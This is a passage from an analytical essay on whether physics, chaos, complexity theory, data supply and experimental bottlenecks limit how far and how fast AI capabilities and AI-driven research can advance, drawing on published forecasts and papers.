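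Multiplying the low values gives about 4 OOMs, and multiplying the high values gives 14. They cut the upper figure to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains may overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs from the first stage gives 6 to 16 OOMs. The cut is also a judgement, and it lowers the midpoint by 2 OOMs, more than most of the individual factors could add.

The largest factor has a serious problem, although it looks the most rigorous. DeepMind's Chinchilla results suggest training a language model on about 20 tokens per parameter. The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ synapses and takes in 10⁹ data points, counting one per second, which is one for every 100,000 synapses. By this standard, the brain is far too large for the amount of data it receives. The Chinchilla formula suggests that a smaller model with more data could reach the same performance with 4.5 orders of magnitude less computation.

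By the same formula, that model has about 250 million parameters and is trained on 8 billion data points. The largest version of GPT-2, released in 2019, was six times bigger and still far less capable than a human mind. The formula therefore can't apply to the brain with its published constants. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain may scale quite differently, and their range for this factor is suitably wide.

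Longer training also requires more data. Under the Chinchilla rule, training with the full 10²⁴ FLOP would take nearly 2 trillion data points, or about 1,800 human lifetimes of experience. Only an AI developer with plenty of good data could take advantage of the longer training.

The shorter note by Forethought, where Davidson works, gives about 12 OOMs for software, compared with 11 in the longer paper. The note starts from a GPT-6 trained with 10²⁹ FLOP, 5 OOMs above a human lifetime, and adds the same 4 to 10 OOMs. This gives a range of 9 to 15 OOMs, and the estimate is its midpoint. The two papers' figures agree because they share the second stage, so their agreement is not independent evidence for either.

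### The head start from evolution

One objection is that a lifetime is the wrong comparison, because evolution did much of the learning in advance. A newborn brain is already structured to process faces, speech and moving objects, while an AI model begins with random numbers. Cotra's forecast included an estimate for evolution. If all the nervous systems alive at any time together performed 10²⁵ FLOP per second for 10¹⁶ seconds, evolution took 10⁴¹ FLOP. A system trained with 10²⁸ FLOP would then be 13 orders of magnitude more efficient than evolution.

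However, evolution can pass on only what fits into the genome. Its three billion base pairs hold about 6 × 10⁹ bits, and Davidson and Houlden use a lower figure of about 10⁹. If an adult brain stores around 5 bits in each of 10¹⁴ synapses, the genome could specify at most about a hundred-thousandth of the brain's contents, so nearly everything a physicist knows must come from experience.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because a few well-chosen bits can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. At 10 bits per word, the 150 million words that a young person has encountered carry only about 1.5 × 10⁹ bits, so the genome could in principle hold more information about language than a child ever hears. A better reply is that people also learn quickly in areas that evolution can't have prepared them for. Programming is less than a century old, yet students learn it in a few years from a small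 fraction of the code that AI models train on. Evolution must have produced a good general way of learning, which is what AI developers want.

The evolutionary comparison, unlike the lifetime one, concerns how hard it is to find a human-level learner. *Biological bounds on requirements for human-level AI* treats evolution as an upper bound on that difficulty, provided that researchers search at least as well as evolution did and that evolution wasn't unusually lucky. The genome limits how complicated the learning algorithm can be, but we can infer almost nothing about how hard an algorithm is to find from the fact that it is fairly simple. AI research corresponds to evolution in this comparison. Developers only need to make a discovery once for every later training run to benefit from it, and they can copy a finished network, which isn't possible with a brain. The lifetime figure is therefore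 a reasonable guide to how efficient learning can become, but a poor guide to how soon that will happen.

### Is the brain already optimal?

If the brain were close to the best possible learner, AI could learn only slightly more efficiently than it does. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* is the best-known argument of this kind, though it mostly concerns hardware. Cannell points out that if brains were 6 orders of magnitude below the practical limits on energy efficiency, about two decades of chip progress would remain after AI matched them, and an intelligence explosion could make that progress much faster. If brains are already near those limits, most of the possible improvement will have happened by the time AI matches them.

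Cannell supports the second view with two estimates. A wire needs at least about 10⁻¹⁹ joules to carry one bit one nanometre, so the brain's wiring should need between 0.1 and 1 watt. Multiplying at 8-bit precision in an analogue device takes about 100,000 charge carriers, which comes to another 0.1 to 1 watt for all the synapses. The brain uses 10 to 20 watts. He concludes that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the limit for a machine of its size, and within a few orders of magnitude of the limit for a machine of any size.

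Forethought derives a maximum of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J from Landauer's limit. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 20 watts, the brain performs 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/J, nearly 6 OOMs less. This result is very different from Cannell's because Forethought counts only 10 erased bits per operation, while Cannell includes the energy needed for every nanometre of wire and every charge carrier.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* objects that Cannell presents engineering difficulties as laws of thermodynamics. Even if the brain were the most efficient computer anyone could build, thermodynamics would not be the reason. Moving a bit doesn't erase it, and light can carry one over a long distance with almost no extra energy. Cannell has replied that he means conventional computers and accepts that reversible ones could do better. On that reading, he has estimated an effective limit for conventional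 computers rather than a hard limit, though his estimate may be useful for forecasting the next few decades of chips.

Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* reports that axons, the long fibres of neurons, may already be about as thin as physics allows. If they were any thinner, random openings of single ion channels would set off false signals. This limit doesn't apply to metal wires, because they have no ion channels.

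The debate also has little bearing on Davidson and Houlden's estimate, which concerns how many operations it takes to learn something. Cannell calculates the energy needed for each operation, and a brain that used as little energy as possible for each one could still waste most of its operations. Cannell says he doesn't directly address the efficiency of the brain's software.

Evolution tuned both the brain's hardware and its learning for survival under tight constraints, so the quality of the hardware doesn't show that the learning is equally good. *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near* points out that the brain has to run on 20 watts and fit through a birth canal, constraints that don't apply to a data centre. Some people also learn far faster than others with brains of about the same size and power consumption, so the typical brain can't be the best possible learner even under those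 constraints.

### The dispute over the evidence

A LessWrong commenter objected that Davidson and Houlden's paper contained no evidence about the limits. The paper allows a factor of 3 to 30 for a fundamentally better learning algorithm, and the commenter asked why it couldn't be 300, or 3 million. Known physical limits barely constrain the answer. The commenter worried that the simulations and equations around such numbers would make readers think the numbers were well founded.

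Davidson replied that the paper offers five kinds of evidence:

1. Research on AI software may already face such steep diminishing returns that progress would fade early.
2. Ten OOMs would be a very large gain by the standards of machine learning and most other technologies.
3. The gap between AI and human learning is itself informative, and a much larger or smaller gap should change people's expectations.
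4. For some of the gains beyond the brain, such as longer training and human variation, a reader can see roughly where the number comes from.
5. For the others, people with relevant expertise named possible improvements and guessed their size. They might have found none, but they found several.

The first two points concern how far progress is likely to get, not where the limit lies. The historical comparison is also weaker than it seems, as another commenter pointed out. Epoch AI's 100-fold gain in three years is the reduction in computation needed to match GPT-2. Davidson and Houlden's figure is for getting more capability from the same computation, where they expect much more room for improvement. The commenter added that the cost of transistors fell by about 8 orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson answered that transistors started out far worse than anything evolution had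 produced. That is a fair reply, since gains come more easily from a poor starting point.

The third point is the strongest, but it supports only the first 2 to 6 OOMs. The last two points give good reasons to think the brain isn't the limit, but very weak support for any particular estimate of how far beyond it the limit lies. Davidson largely conceded this. He called the allowance for a better learning algorithm especially ungrounded and agreed that the true uncertainty about the limit is much wider than the range in the simulations. He also thought a week of research and interviews could substantially improve the estimate, which suggests that little work had gone into it despite its importance.

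### A minimum without a maximum

The limit on learning efficiency is therefore at least as high as the brain's efficiency. This lower bound is fairly secure for data, because counting words doesn't depend on how many operations a synapse is worth. People show that about 5 OOMs less text can be enough, at least for a learner with a body and an inherited brain structure. For computation, the bound is only as reliable as the estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP. If Dettmers were right about the brain, the bound would imply no room for improvement.

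We can't infer the maximum possible learning efficiency from the human brain. Evolution stopped improving the brain when the benefits in food and surviving children no longer outweighed the burdens, and that point may be just below the limit or far below it. *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* recommends similar restraint in using comparisons with the brain to forecast dates.

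The missing maximum matters more when progress is faster. If algorithms keep getting three times more efficient each year, AI would take about 8 years to close a gap of 4 OOMs with the brain, and about 34 years to cover all 16. A ten-year forecast at that rate depends mostly on the first stage of the estimate, which has some evidence behind it. The guesses in the second stage become important if AI research speeds up several-fold, the case Davidson and Houlden set out to study.

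## Limits on prediction, problem-solving and experiment

Even an ideal learner would face events it can't predict, problems that take too long to solve and experiments that take time to run. But these limits mostly apply to people too, and an AI system only has to do better than people to outcompete them. It therefore matters whether each limit holds AI back more than it holds people back.

### The prediction horizon

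In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If a forecast starts with an error e that doubles every T days, it becomes useless when the error reaches some tolerance E, which happens after

T log₂(E/e)

days. This time is the *prediction horizon*. Because it depends on a logarithm, better measurements extend it very little. Measuring 1,000 times more precisely adds only about ten doubling times, and the next thousandfold improvement adds another ten.

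AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, uses pinball to illustrate a limit on prediction. The uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an initial error the size of an atom has grown about 240 million times (5¹²) and is as large as a disk. Measuring the ball's initial position a thousand times more precisely, if that were possible, would extend the prediction by only four bounces.

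In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), Heninger and Johnson use chaos to argue that some abilities have a low ceiling. A task can leave little room for improvement because it is easy, like tic-tac-toe, at which people can't be beaten, or because it is too hard for anyone. Forecasters can reduce errors such as those from instruments or rounding, but they can't remove quantum uncertainty, which chaos can amplify until it affects visible events.

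Weather is the standard example. According to Heninger and Johnson, simulations of the atmosphere become useless after about 10 days, when historical averages for the location predict better. In 2019 the meteorologist Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that reducing the initial errors tenfold would extend forecasts of day-to-day weather by up to five days. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so this implies that errors double about every day and a half.

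The atmosphere probably has a final limit on how far ahead it can be predicted, even though the formula would let enough precision extend the horizon indefinitely. Edward Lorenz, a founder of the modern study of chaos, argued in 1969 that the limit arises because small patterns change faster than large ones. In a simple version of the argument, errors in eddies of one size take a certain time to spread to eddies twice as large, and this time shrinks by a factor of 0.63 with each halving of the size. Removing errors at ever smaller sizes therefore adds ever shorter periods to the horizon. The total is the first period multiplied by 1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …, a sum that never exceeds about 2.7, however fine the measurements. Lorenz estimated the limit at about 17 days, and *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives two weeks.

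Machine learning has improved forecasts mostly within this limit. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, was trained on about four decades of weather data. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute and beat Europe's leading physics-based forecast on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures.

A 2025 study by Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim suggests that the limit on weather prediction may be further away. They adjusted the starting conditions they gave GraphCast, which reduced its ten-day errors by 86 per cent, and its forecasts still had some skill after 30 days. But they chose the adjustments using the weather that followed, which forecasters can't know in advance. The same adjustments reduced another model's errors by at most 21 per cent, so much of the gain probably came from correcting GraphCast's own faults. In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig found that an AI weather model failed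 to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, so these models may make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

Chaos also leaves many statistics predictable. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in London on a particular day next January, but the average rainfall for the month is much easier to predict. Heninger and Johnson caution that in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably.

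### Steering without predicting

Heninger and Johnson infer that intelligence becomes much less useful when it can't improve predictions. A reader of *You can't predict a game of pinball* objected that the calculation describes a table with no player, so it can't show how well anyone could play. Another reader, replying to *Superintelligence is not omniscience* on LessWrong, pointed out that an expert player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it. People likewise prepare for weather they can't forecast.

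The objection is right wherever someone can measure and correct the system often enough. If a controller removes the new error once every doubling time, the error never more than doubles, even though a forecast ten doubling times ahead would be hopeless. Chaos can even help, because small pushes have large effects. In the 1980s NASA used small engine burns and several passes by the Moon to redirect an old spacecraft to a comet. An AI that reacts faster than people do could control systems that are too unstable for people to control. The limit on prediction remains where no one can intervene, as with next month's weather.

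Human behaviour is also partly chaotic. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reports both chaotic and non-chaotic processes at every scale from molecules to societies, and rejects the strong claim that nothing about people is predictable. Heninger and Johnson argue that unpredictable people would be harder to manipulate. Unpredictability matters most for precise, long-term control of one person. It matters less to a swindler who writes to 10,000 people, because a few replies are enough and the swindler doesn't need to know in advance who will send them.

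A small advantage in prediction can also be enough if it applies many times. Someone with a 51 per cent chance of winning each even-money bet has nearly a 98 per cent chance of being ahead after 10,000 bets. The same advantage makes almost no difference on a single bet. Chaos therefore protects people best when the outcome depends on one unpredictable event.

### Questions that no program can always answer

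The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose that a program H could always do this correctly. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H predicts that D will stop, and stops if H predicts that D will run forever. H is wrong either way, so no such H can exist.

*What are the limits of superintelligence?* explains why an AI system could still check improvements to its own code despite this theorem. The theorem rules out a method that gives the right answer for every program, but a useful tool can return "don't know" for some of them. Software companies already use tools that prove that particular programs stop. If an AI system can't analyse one design, it can try another that is easier to analyse.

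Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic contains some statements that can be neither proved nor disproved within it. This would constrain a *Gödel machine*, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber that changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Developers who test their changes by experiment don't need such a proof.

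Neither theorem gives people an advantage over AI unless human minds can do something that no computer can. Genewein and colleagues mention Roger Penrose's proposal that understanding consciousness may require new, possibly incomputable physics. They also note that most researchers accept that a computer could in principle simulate any physical process.

### Hard problems with good answers

Many solvable problems still seem to take far too long. A problem belongs to the class *NP* if a correct "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check quickly. For example, if the question is whether a delivery route shorter than 500 kilometres exists, the evidence is a route whose distances add up to less than that. An *NP-hard* problem, such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities, is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case of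 an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the case's size.

If a problem with n variables really takes 2ⁿ steps to solve, a million times more computation adds only about 20 variables to the largest problem that can be solved. As with chaos, a huge increase in resources yields a small gain. But this limit applies to exact answers in the hardest cases, which people seldom need.

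Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes how Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be more than 0.01 per cent shorter. A delivery company could have used the route as soon as Helsgaun found it, but proving that it was the shortest took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years on a single computer.

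Whether a method can guarantee a good answer depends on the problem, even among variants of finding the shortest tour of a set of cities. If going directly between two cities is never longer than a detour, a method from 1976 always finds a tour at most 50 per cent longer than the shortest. If the distances can be arbitrary numbers, even guaranteeing a tour within 1,000 times the shortest is NP-hard. Genewein and colleagues write that practically useful limits on AI would have to come from problems that are hard and also resist approximation. Perfect chess is out of reach, for example, but programs that play far from perfectly beat every person. Theory has much less to offer about problems that also resist approximation.

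Cryptographers choose problems whose typical cases are hard. Even with the 10⁴⁰ operations a year that might be feasible on Earth, trying every 256-bit key would take about 10³⁷ years. An attacker can instead steal the key or exploit a fault in the software, and AI may do both better than people.

### Limits that are only conjectures

Many supposed limits in complexity theory are unproved, unlike the halting theorem. One is the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The hypothesis is that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero.

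In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an AI-generated proof that the exponential time hypothesis is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by two computer scientists, treats the hypothesis as refuted, though its author had not checked the proof. According to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, are helping to organise an independent review. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that the researcher Daniel Lokshtanov said about 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need another look.

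The practical effect is probably tiny. The new algorithm takes about 2 to the power

C n log log n/√(log n)

steps, for some constant C. The best earlier algorithm takes about 1.307ⁿ. If C is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the new one becomes faster only above about 10⁷⁸ variables, close to the number of atoms in the observable universe. A different C could move that point a long way, but Impagliazzo too expects no immediate consequences for almost anyone.

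AI is also helping to establish limits. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports claimed proofs that some easily defined algebraic expressions cannot be calculated efficiently. It also reports OpenAI's claim that multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n²·²⁵ steps and that no method can lower the exponent. Computers have checked the formal proofs, but the site found no public record of a full review by mathematicians. It is still unknown whether all NP problems have fast algorithms. A forecaster who relies on an unproved limit of this kind should allow for the chance that an AI system will disprove it.

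### Do language models fail above a certain complexity?

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, derive a limit on language models themselves:

1. For a prompt of N tokens, a model that represents each token by d numbers performs about N²d operations, whatever the prompt asks for.
2. Some tasks take more steps than that, as a theorem from 1965 implies.
3. The model must therefore get such a task wrong, or get it right only by accident.
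4. A second model can't reliably check the answer, because checking often takes at least as many steps as the task.

They support the first step by measuring a version of Meta's Llama with about 3 billion parameters, which performed 109,243,372,873 operations for any prompt of 17 tokens. This supports the core of the argument, that a model does a limited amount of computation per token. It therefore can't run a program for 10¹⁵ steps and print the result as its next word.

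Their theorem makes a much stronger claim, that a model will "unavoidably hallucinate" on any task of complexity n³ or higher if n is smaller than N. One of their examples contradicts this. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the usual method takes n³ multiplications, but the prompt has to contain both matrices, so N is at least 2n². The model then performs at least 4n⁴d operations, which is more than the task requires, so a lack of operations would not explain any mistakes it makes.

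The argument is also weak when applied to long reasoning, because a model performs a new round of computation for every token it writes and can use earlier tokens as notes. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that idealised transformers can solve every problem in the class P if the number of reasoning steps may grow as a power of the input length. P contains all yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows in the same way. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them.

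Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning helps, because each step can still do only a limited amount of computation and there are too few tokens for many tasks. But many limited steps can add up to a long computation, as they do in any computer. Their point about tokens is stronger. They cite a 2025 Apple study in which reasoning models failed at larger versions of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n disks. Twenty disks take over a million moves, and a model might need 10 million tokens to write them out.

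A model that can run code avoids this, because a program of about ten lines can print all the moves. The token limit doesn't fully explain Apple's results. Its researchers found that the models reasoned less as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the models failed, even when they had tokens left. Complexity theory doesn't predict this weakness in the models tested.

Checking is often easier than Sikka and Sikka suggest. They say that verifying the shortest route through 20 cities means comparing about 10¹⁷ routes, but a method from 1962 takes around 400 million steps, which a laptop can do in seconds. Similarly, one can check that C is the product of matrices A and B by comparing A(Bx) with Cx for a random column x of zeros and ones. A wrong product passes at most half the time, so its chance of passing 20 checks, each with a new x, is below one in a million. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices,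 the 20 checks take 60 million multiplications, while computing the product by the standard method takes a billion.

Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together can do more than one model alone. The limit they describe is therefore mainly a reason not to trust a model's single quick answer to a long calculation. People have the same problem and use pencil, paper and computers to solve it.

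*Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) uses a different argument, related to the halting problem, to show that for any computable language model, one can construct a question-answering task on which it makes mistakes. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't explain hallucinations on problems the model is computationally able to solve, and most everyday mistakes are of this kind. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts that some errors must remain, but argues that enough good training data can make them very rare.

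### Concepts that nobody has written down

AI has advanced fastest where computers can check its answers. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved this famous conjecture, and that specialists in formal proof verified the result. It quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods should extend to anything one can definitely test. In natural science, however, someone first has to find the right concepts, and a test may take years.

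Genewein and colleagues call the first difficulty the *abstraction barrier*, a hypothesis from their co-author Alexander Lerchner. Under this hypothesis, AI systems trained mainly on human writing may be able to recombine human concepts but not form new ones from raw observations. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on the usual amount of text, but text that contains only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model could derive general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics.

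The thought experiment mixes missing concepts with missing evidence. Kepler had published the relevant evidence for Newton's law by 1619. He found that the square of a planet's orbital period P is proportional to the cube of its distance r from the Sun. For a circular orbit, the acceleration towards the Sun is proportional to r/P², and therefore to 1/r². Deriving this takes one line of algebra for anyone who has the concept of acceleration towards the Sun. A model's failure to find the inverse-square relation from Kepler's results would support the hypothesis. Quantum mechanics rests on measurements from long after Newton, and people with only the older texts couldn't have discovered it either.

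Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a test that separates the two better, which is whether AI could find general relativity with the information Einstein had. In 2025 he thought it clearly could not. Genewein and colleagues see most of AI's discoveries so far as exploration within human-made concepts. The Riemann proof doesn't clearly settle the matter, because Alpöge says its argument descends from an older method.

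Unlike chaos or NP-hardness, the abstraction barrier would limit AI specifically. It would also be the easiest of these limits to remove, because it depends on how developers train their systems. AI systems might overcome it by learning from sensors and experiments, and even if they didn't, large groups of them might surpass people.

### Experiments take time

New concepts about the physical world also have to be tested against it. Genewein and colleagues call this the *embodied bottleneck*. An AI system could propose a new drug or material in seconds, but testing it means waiting for cells to grow or chemicals to react. Progress that depended on such tests could be no faster than experimental science. AI could speed up experiments in three ways.

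Simulation can replace some experiments. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts in minutes the shapes of proteins that could take laboratories months or years to determine. But it learned from well over 100,000 shapes that laboratories had measured. It also doesn't predict whether a drug will help a patient, which depends on many processes that nobody understands well enough to simulate.

Parallel tests can replace a sequence of tests. Suppose engineers want to know, to one part in a million, how much load an alloy can bear for a month. Testing one sample at a time, they can halve the range each month and finish in 20 months. With 999 samples at a time, each round divides the range by 1,000, so they finish in two months. A million samples would reduce this to one month, but more samples couldn't reduce it further because each test takes a month.

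Choosing better experiments can shorten tests. Many chemical reactions roughly double in speed for every 10 °C rise in temperature. At that rate, a battery ages about 16 times faster at 65 °C than at 25 °C, so engineers can simulate 15 years of ageing in 11 months. But higher temperatures may also start reactions that would never affect the battery in normal use. Someone who understands the chemistry better can speed up the test more without being misled by these reactions.

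### What intelligence could shorten in a drug trial

Lecanemab, a drug that slows Alzheimer's disease, took about 51 months to go from the first patient in its main trial in March 2019 to full approval in the United States in July 2023.

| Stage | Duration | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting 1,795 patients | 24 months | A more effective drug, better selection of patients, more hospitals |
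| Treating the last patients | 18 months | Only an earlier measurement that reliably predicts the outcome |
| Analysis, application and review | 9 months | Faster analysis and paperwork, and a faster regulator |

A more effective drug needs a smaller trial. To have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference δ between two groups, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers need about

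21(σ/δ)²

patients in each group, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. An effect of a quarter of a standard deviation takes 336 patients per group, and one twice as large takes only 84. At the same rate of recruitment, doubling the effect would cut the first stage from 24 months to 6. The whole process would still take 33 months.

Even if intelligence reduced every other stage to nothing, the 18 months of treatment would remain, so the greatest possible speed-up is 51/18, or about 2.8. Measuring an effect that appears sooner could raise that limit. In January 2023 the regulator gave lecanemab preliminary approval because it removed protein deposits from the brain, before ruling on the evidence about patients' decline. But researchers need long trials to learn whether such a measurement predicts patients' outcomes, and to detect side effects that may take five years to appear.

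Intelligence could do much more to increase the rate at which good drugs appear. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved. If better choices raised the success rate from 10 to 40 per cent, the same number of trials would produce four times as many approved drugs, even if no trial became shorter. Companies could also run more trials at once, if they could find the patients and the money.

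AI would have to wait as long as people do for experimental results, which limits how much faster thinking can speed up research. Suppose a scientist thinks for six months and then runs a one-month experiment. An AI system that thinks 30 times as fast would finish the same cycle in 1.2 months, or about six times as fast overall. Even if it thought instantly, it could be at most seven times as fast. It could, however, work on other projects while each experiment runs.

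## Slowdowns that come before any limit

Waiting for experimental results slows research but doesn't put any discovery out of reach. The same is true if ideas become harder to find, new text runs short, or researchers have to queue for chips. Forecasters can easily mistake such a slowdown for a limit.

Suppose that each tenfold increase in computation halves an AI system's error rate on some task. This is a power law, in which the error rate is proportional to C⁻⁰·³ for computation C. How long the improvement takes then depends on how fast computation grows:

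| Computation | Error rate | Years at 10 times a year | Years at 2.5 times a year | Years at 1.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 8% | 1 | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 4% | 2 | 5.0 | 11.4 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 3 | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 4 | 10.1 | 22.7 |

In the formula, the error rate keeps falling toward zero as long as computation keeps increasing. But if yearly growth in computation dropped from 10 times to 1.5 times, the next halving of the error rate would take almost six years instead of one. Even with steady tenfold growth, the yearly improvement shrinks from 8 percentage points to 1, so a chart of test scores would appear to level off.

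Progress can also continue without slowing until it reaches a real limit. A developer that trains on 2.5 times as much text each year has used only 40 per cent of the available text one year before the text runs out. Its results up to then may show no sign of a shortage.

World population growth slowed before it reached a physical limit. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, describes a model from 1960 in which population would become infinite in 2026. Population did rise from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but growth then slowed, mainly because people had fewer children, while the Earth still had food and space for more people.

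### Research gets harder

Thorstad defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that self-improving AI will grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He is willing to assume that AI can come close to human intelligence, but he disputes the growth that the hypothesis predicts after that. His argument does not depend on a limit to intelligence. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the first fish are near the surface and easy to catch, and each later one takes longer.

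He has evidence from several fields. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to over 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. His main example is Moore's law. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that sustaining it in 2014 took about 18 times as many researchers as in 1971.

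AI systems that do research might escape this trend if human weaknesses caused it. Thorstad grants that people struggle to keep up with a growing body of knowledge and that AI would do better, but he argues that the easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them.

The 18-fold figure is less damaging to the hypothesis than it looks. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled 21 to 22 times in that period, so each doubling took only about 14 per cent more research than the one before. The chip industry needed four decades to recruit its extra researchers, whereas developers can copy AI researchers. At the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues estimate, a developer could run 18 times as many copies of the same AI researcher after about 15 months.

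Thorstad also rightly warns that even slowly diminishing returns have a very large effect when they compound over many cycles. But the supply of researchers compounds too. Over the 11 orders of magnitude that Davidson and Houlden take as their midpoint for software, an extra 14 per cent per doubling would multiply the research needed by about 135. If every doubling of software efficiency let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, their number would grow 100 billion-fold over the same range. AI research could therefore become harder much faster than chip research did and still speed up. Whether it would speed up depends on a ratio forecasters call r.

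Nobody knows whether AI software research will hold up against diminishing returns as well as chip research has, and drug research has done far worse than chip research. Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not matter much for research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. His argument is about growth over many orders of magnitude, so it has little bearing on the next few years.

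His argument about bottlenecks, taken from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, could apply sooner. The steps that nobody can speed up limit the speed of the whole process, as in a drug trial. In AI research, the supply of data and the computation for experiments are the parts most likely to lag.

### The supply of text

In 2022 researchers at Epoch AI projected that developers would probably run out of high-quality text before 2026. Two years later they estimated that the public internet held about 300 trillion tokens of usable human-written text, give or take a factor of three, and expected language models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. They moved the date later partly because carefully filtered web pages had turned out to be as useful as books and articles, and because models can learn from the same text several times.

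Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models of 2025 on 36 trillion tokens, equivalent to an eighth of this stock. If the amount grew 2.5-fold a year, developers would use up the stock in 2027. But Qwen3's tokens already included synthetic text, such as textbooks and exercises that Alibaba's older models had written.

The Chinchilla formula for prediction error, or loss, can be used to estimate the effect of a text shortage. Its data term shrinks by nearly half for each tenfold increase in text. That term added about 0.16 to Chinchilla's loss at 1.4 trillion tokens and would add about 0.04 at 300 trillion. Most of the possible reduction in loss from more text of this kind would therefore come before the text ran out, although a small reduction in loss can accompany a large gain in ability.

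Synthetic text can help with the shortage, within limits. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported that when each model is trained on its predecessor's output, later models lose rare patterns and eventually write nonsense. Other researchers found that adding synthetic text to human text, instead of replacing it, can avoid this. Rewriting can also help a model learn more from human text. In a 2025 comparison by Moonshot AI, a model trained ten times on each original text scored 23.8 per cent on a test of facts. A model trained once on each of ten rewritten versions, which contained no new facts about the world, scored 28.9 per cent.

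Reinforcement learning changes the problem more, because nobody has to write out solutions. An AI system attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training strengthens whatever led to success. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that this method alone had raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

In reinforcement learning, however, the system learns very little from each attempt. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, even if the attempt took 10,000 tokens. When the system succeeds only once in 100 attempts, the average falls to 0.08 bits per attempt. Ordinary training provides a correction at every token. Reinforcement learning therefore eases the shortage of text but requires more computation.

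Genewein and colleagues think that AI systems may overcome a shortage of good data relatively smoothly by learning from their own simulated and real interactions. Consistent with this, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and saw no sign that a lack of data would seriously hold the company back in the next 12 months. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was not confident of this because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work.

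### Computation for experiments

A thousand AI researchers could propose a thousand new training methods in an afternoon, but they would need chips to test them. Developers already spend heavily on such tests. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about 5 billion dollars on computation for research in 2024, and that the final training runs of its released models accounted for less than half of that.

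How much this would slow AI researchers depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. Let L be research labour, human or AI, and C the computation for experiments, both relative to today. A standard formula for the speed of progress, again relative to today, is

(0.55 Lᵖ + 0.45 Cᵖ)^(1/p), where σ = 1/(1 − p).

As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes L⁰·⁵⁵ × C⁰·⁴⁵. That is the version proposed by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, adopts. If computation stays constant while labour grows, different values of σ give very different results:

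| σ | Speed with 100 times the labour | Speed with 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 13 | 160 |
| 2 | 35 | 3,100 |

If the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute is below 1, adding labour soon stops helping, and only more chips or experiments that need less compute can speed up research further. If it is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips.

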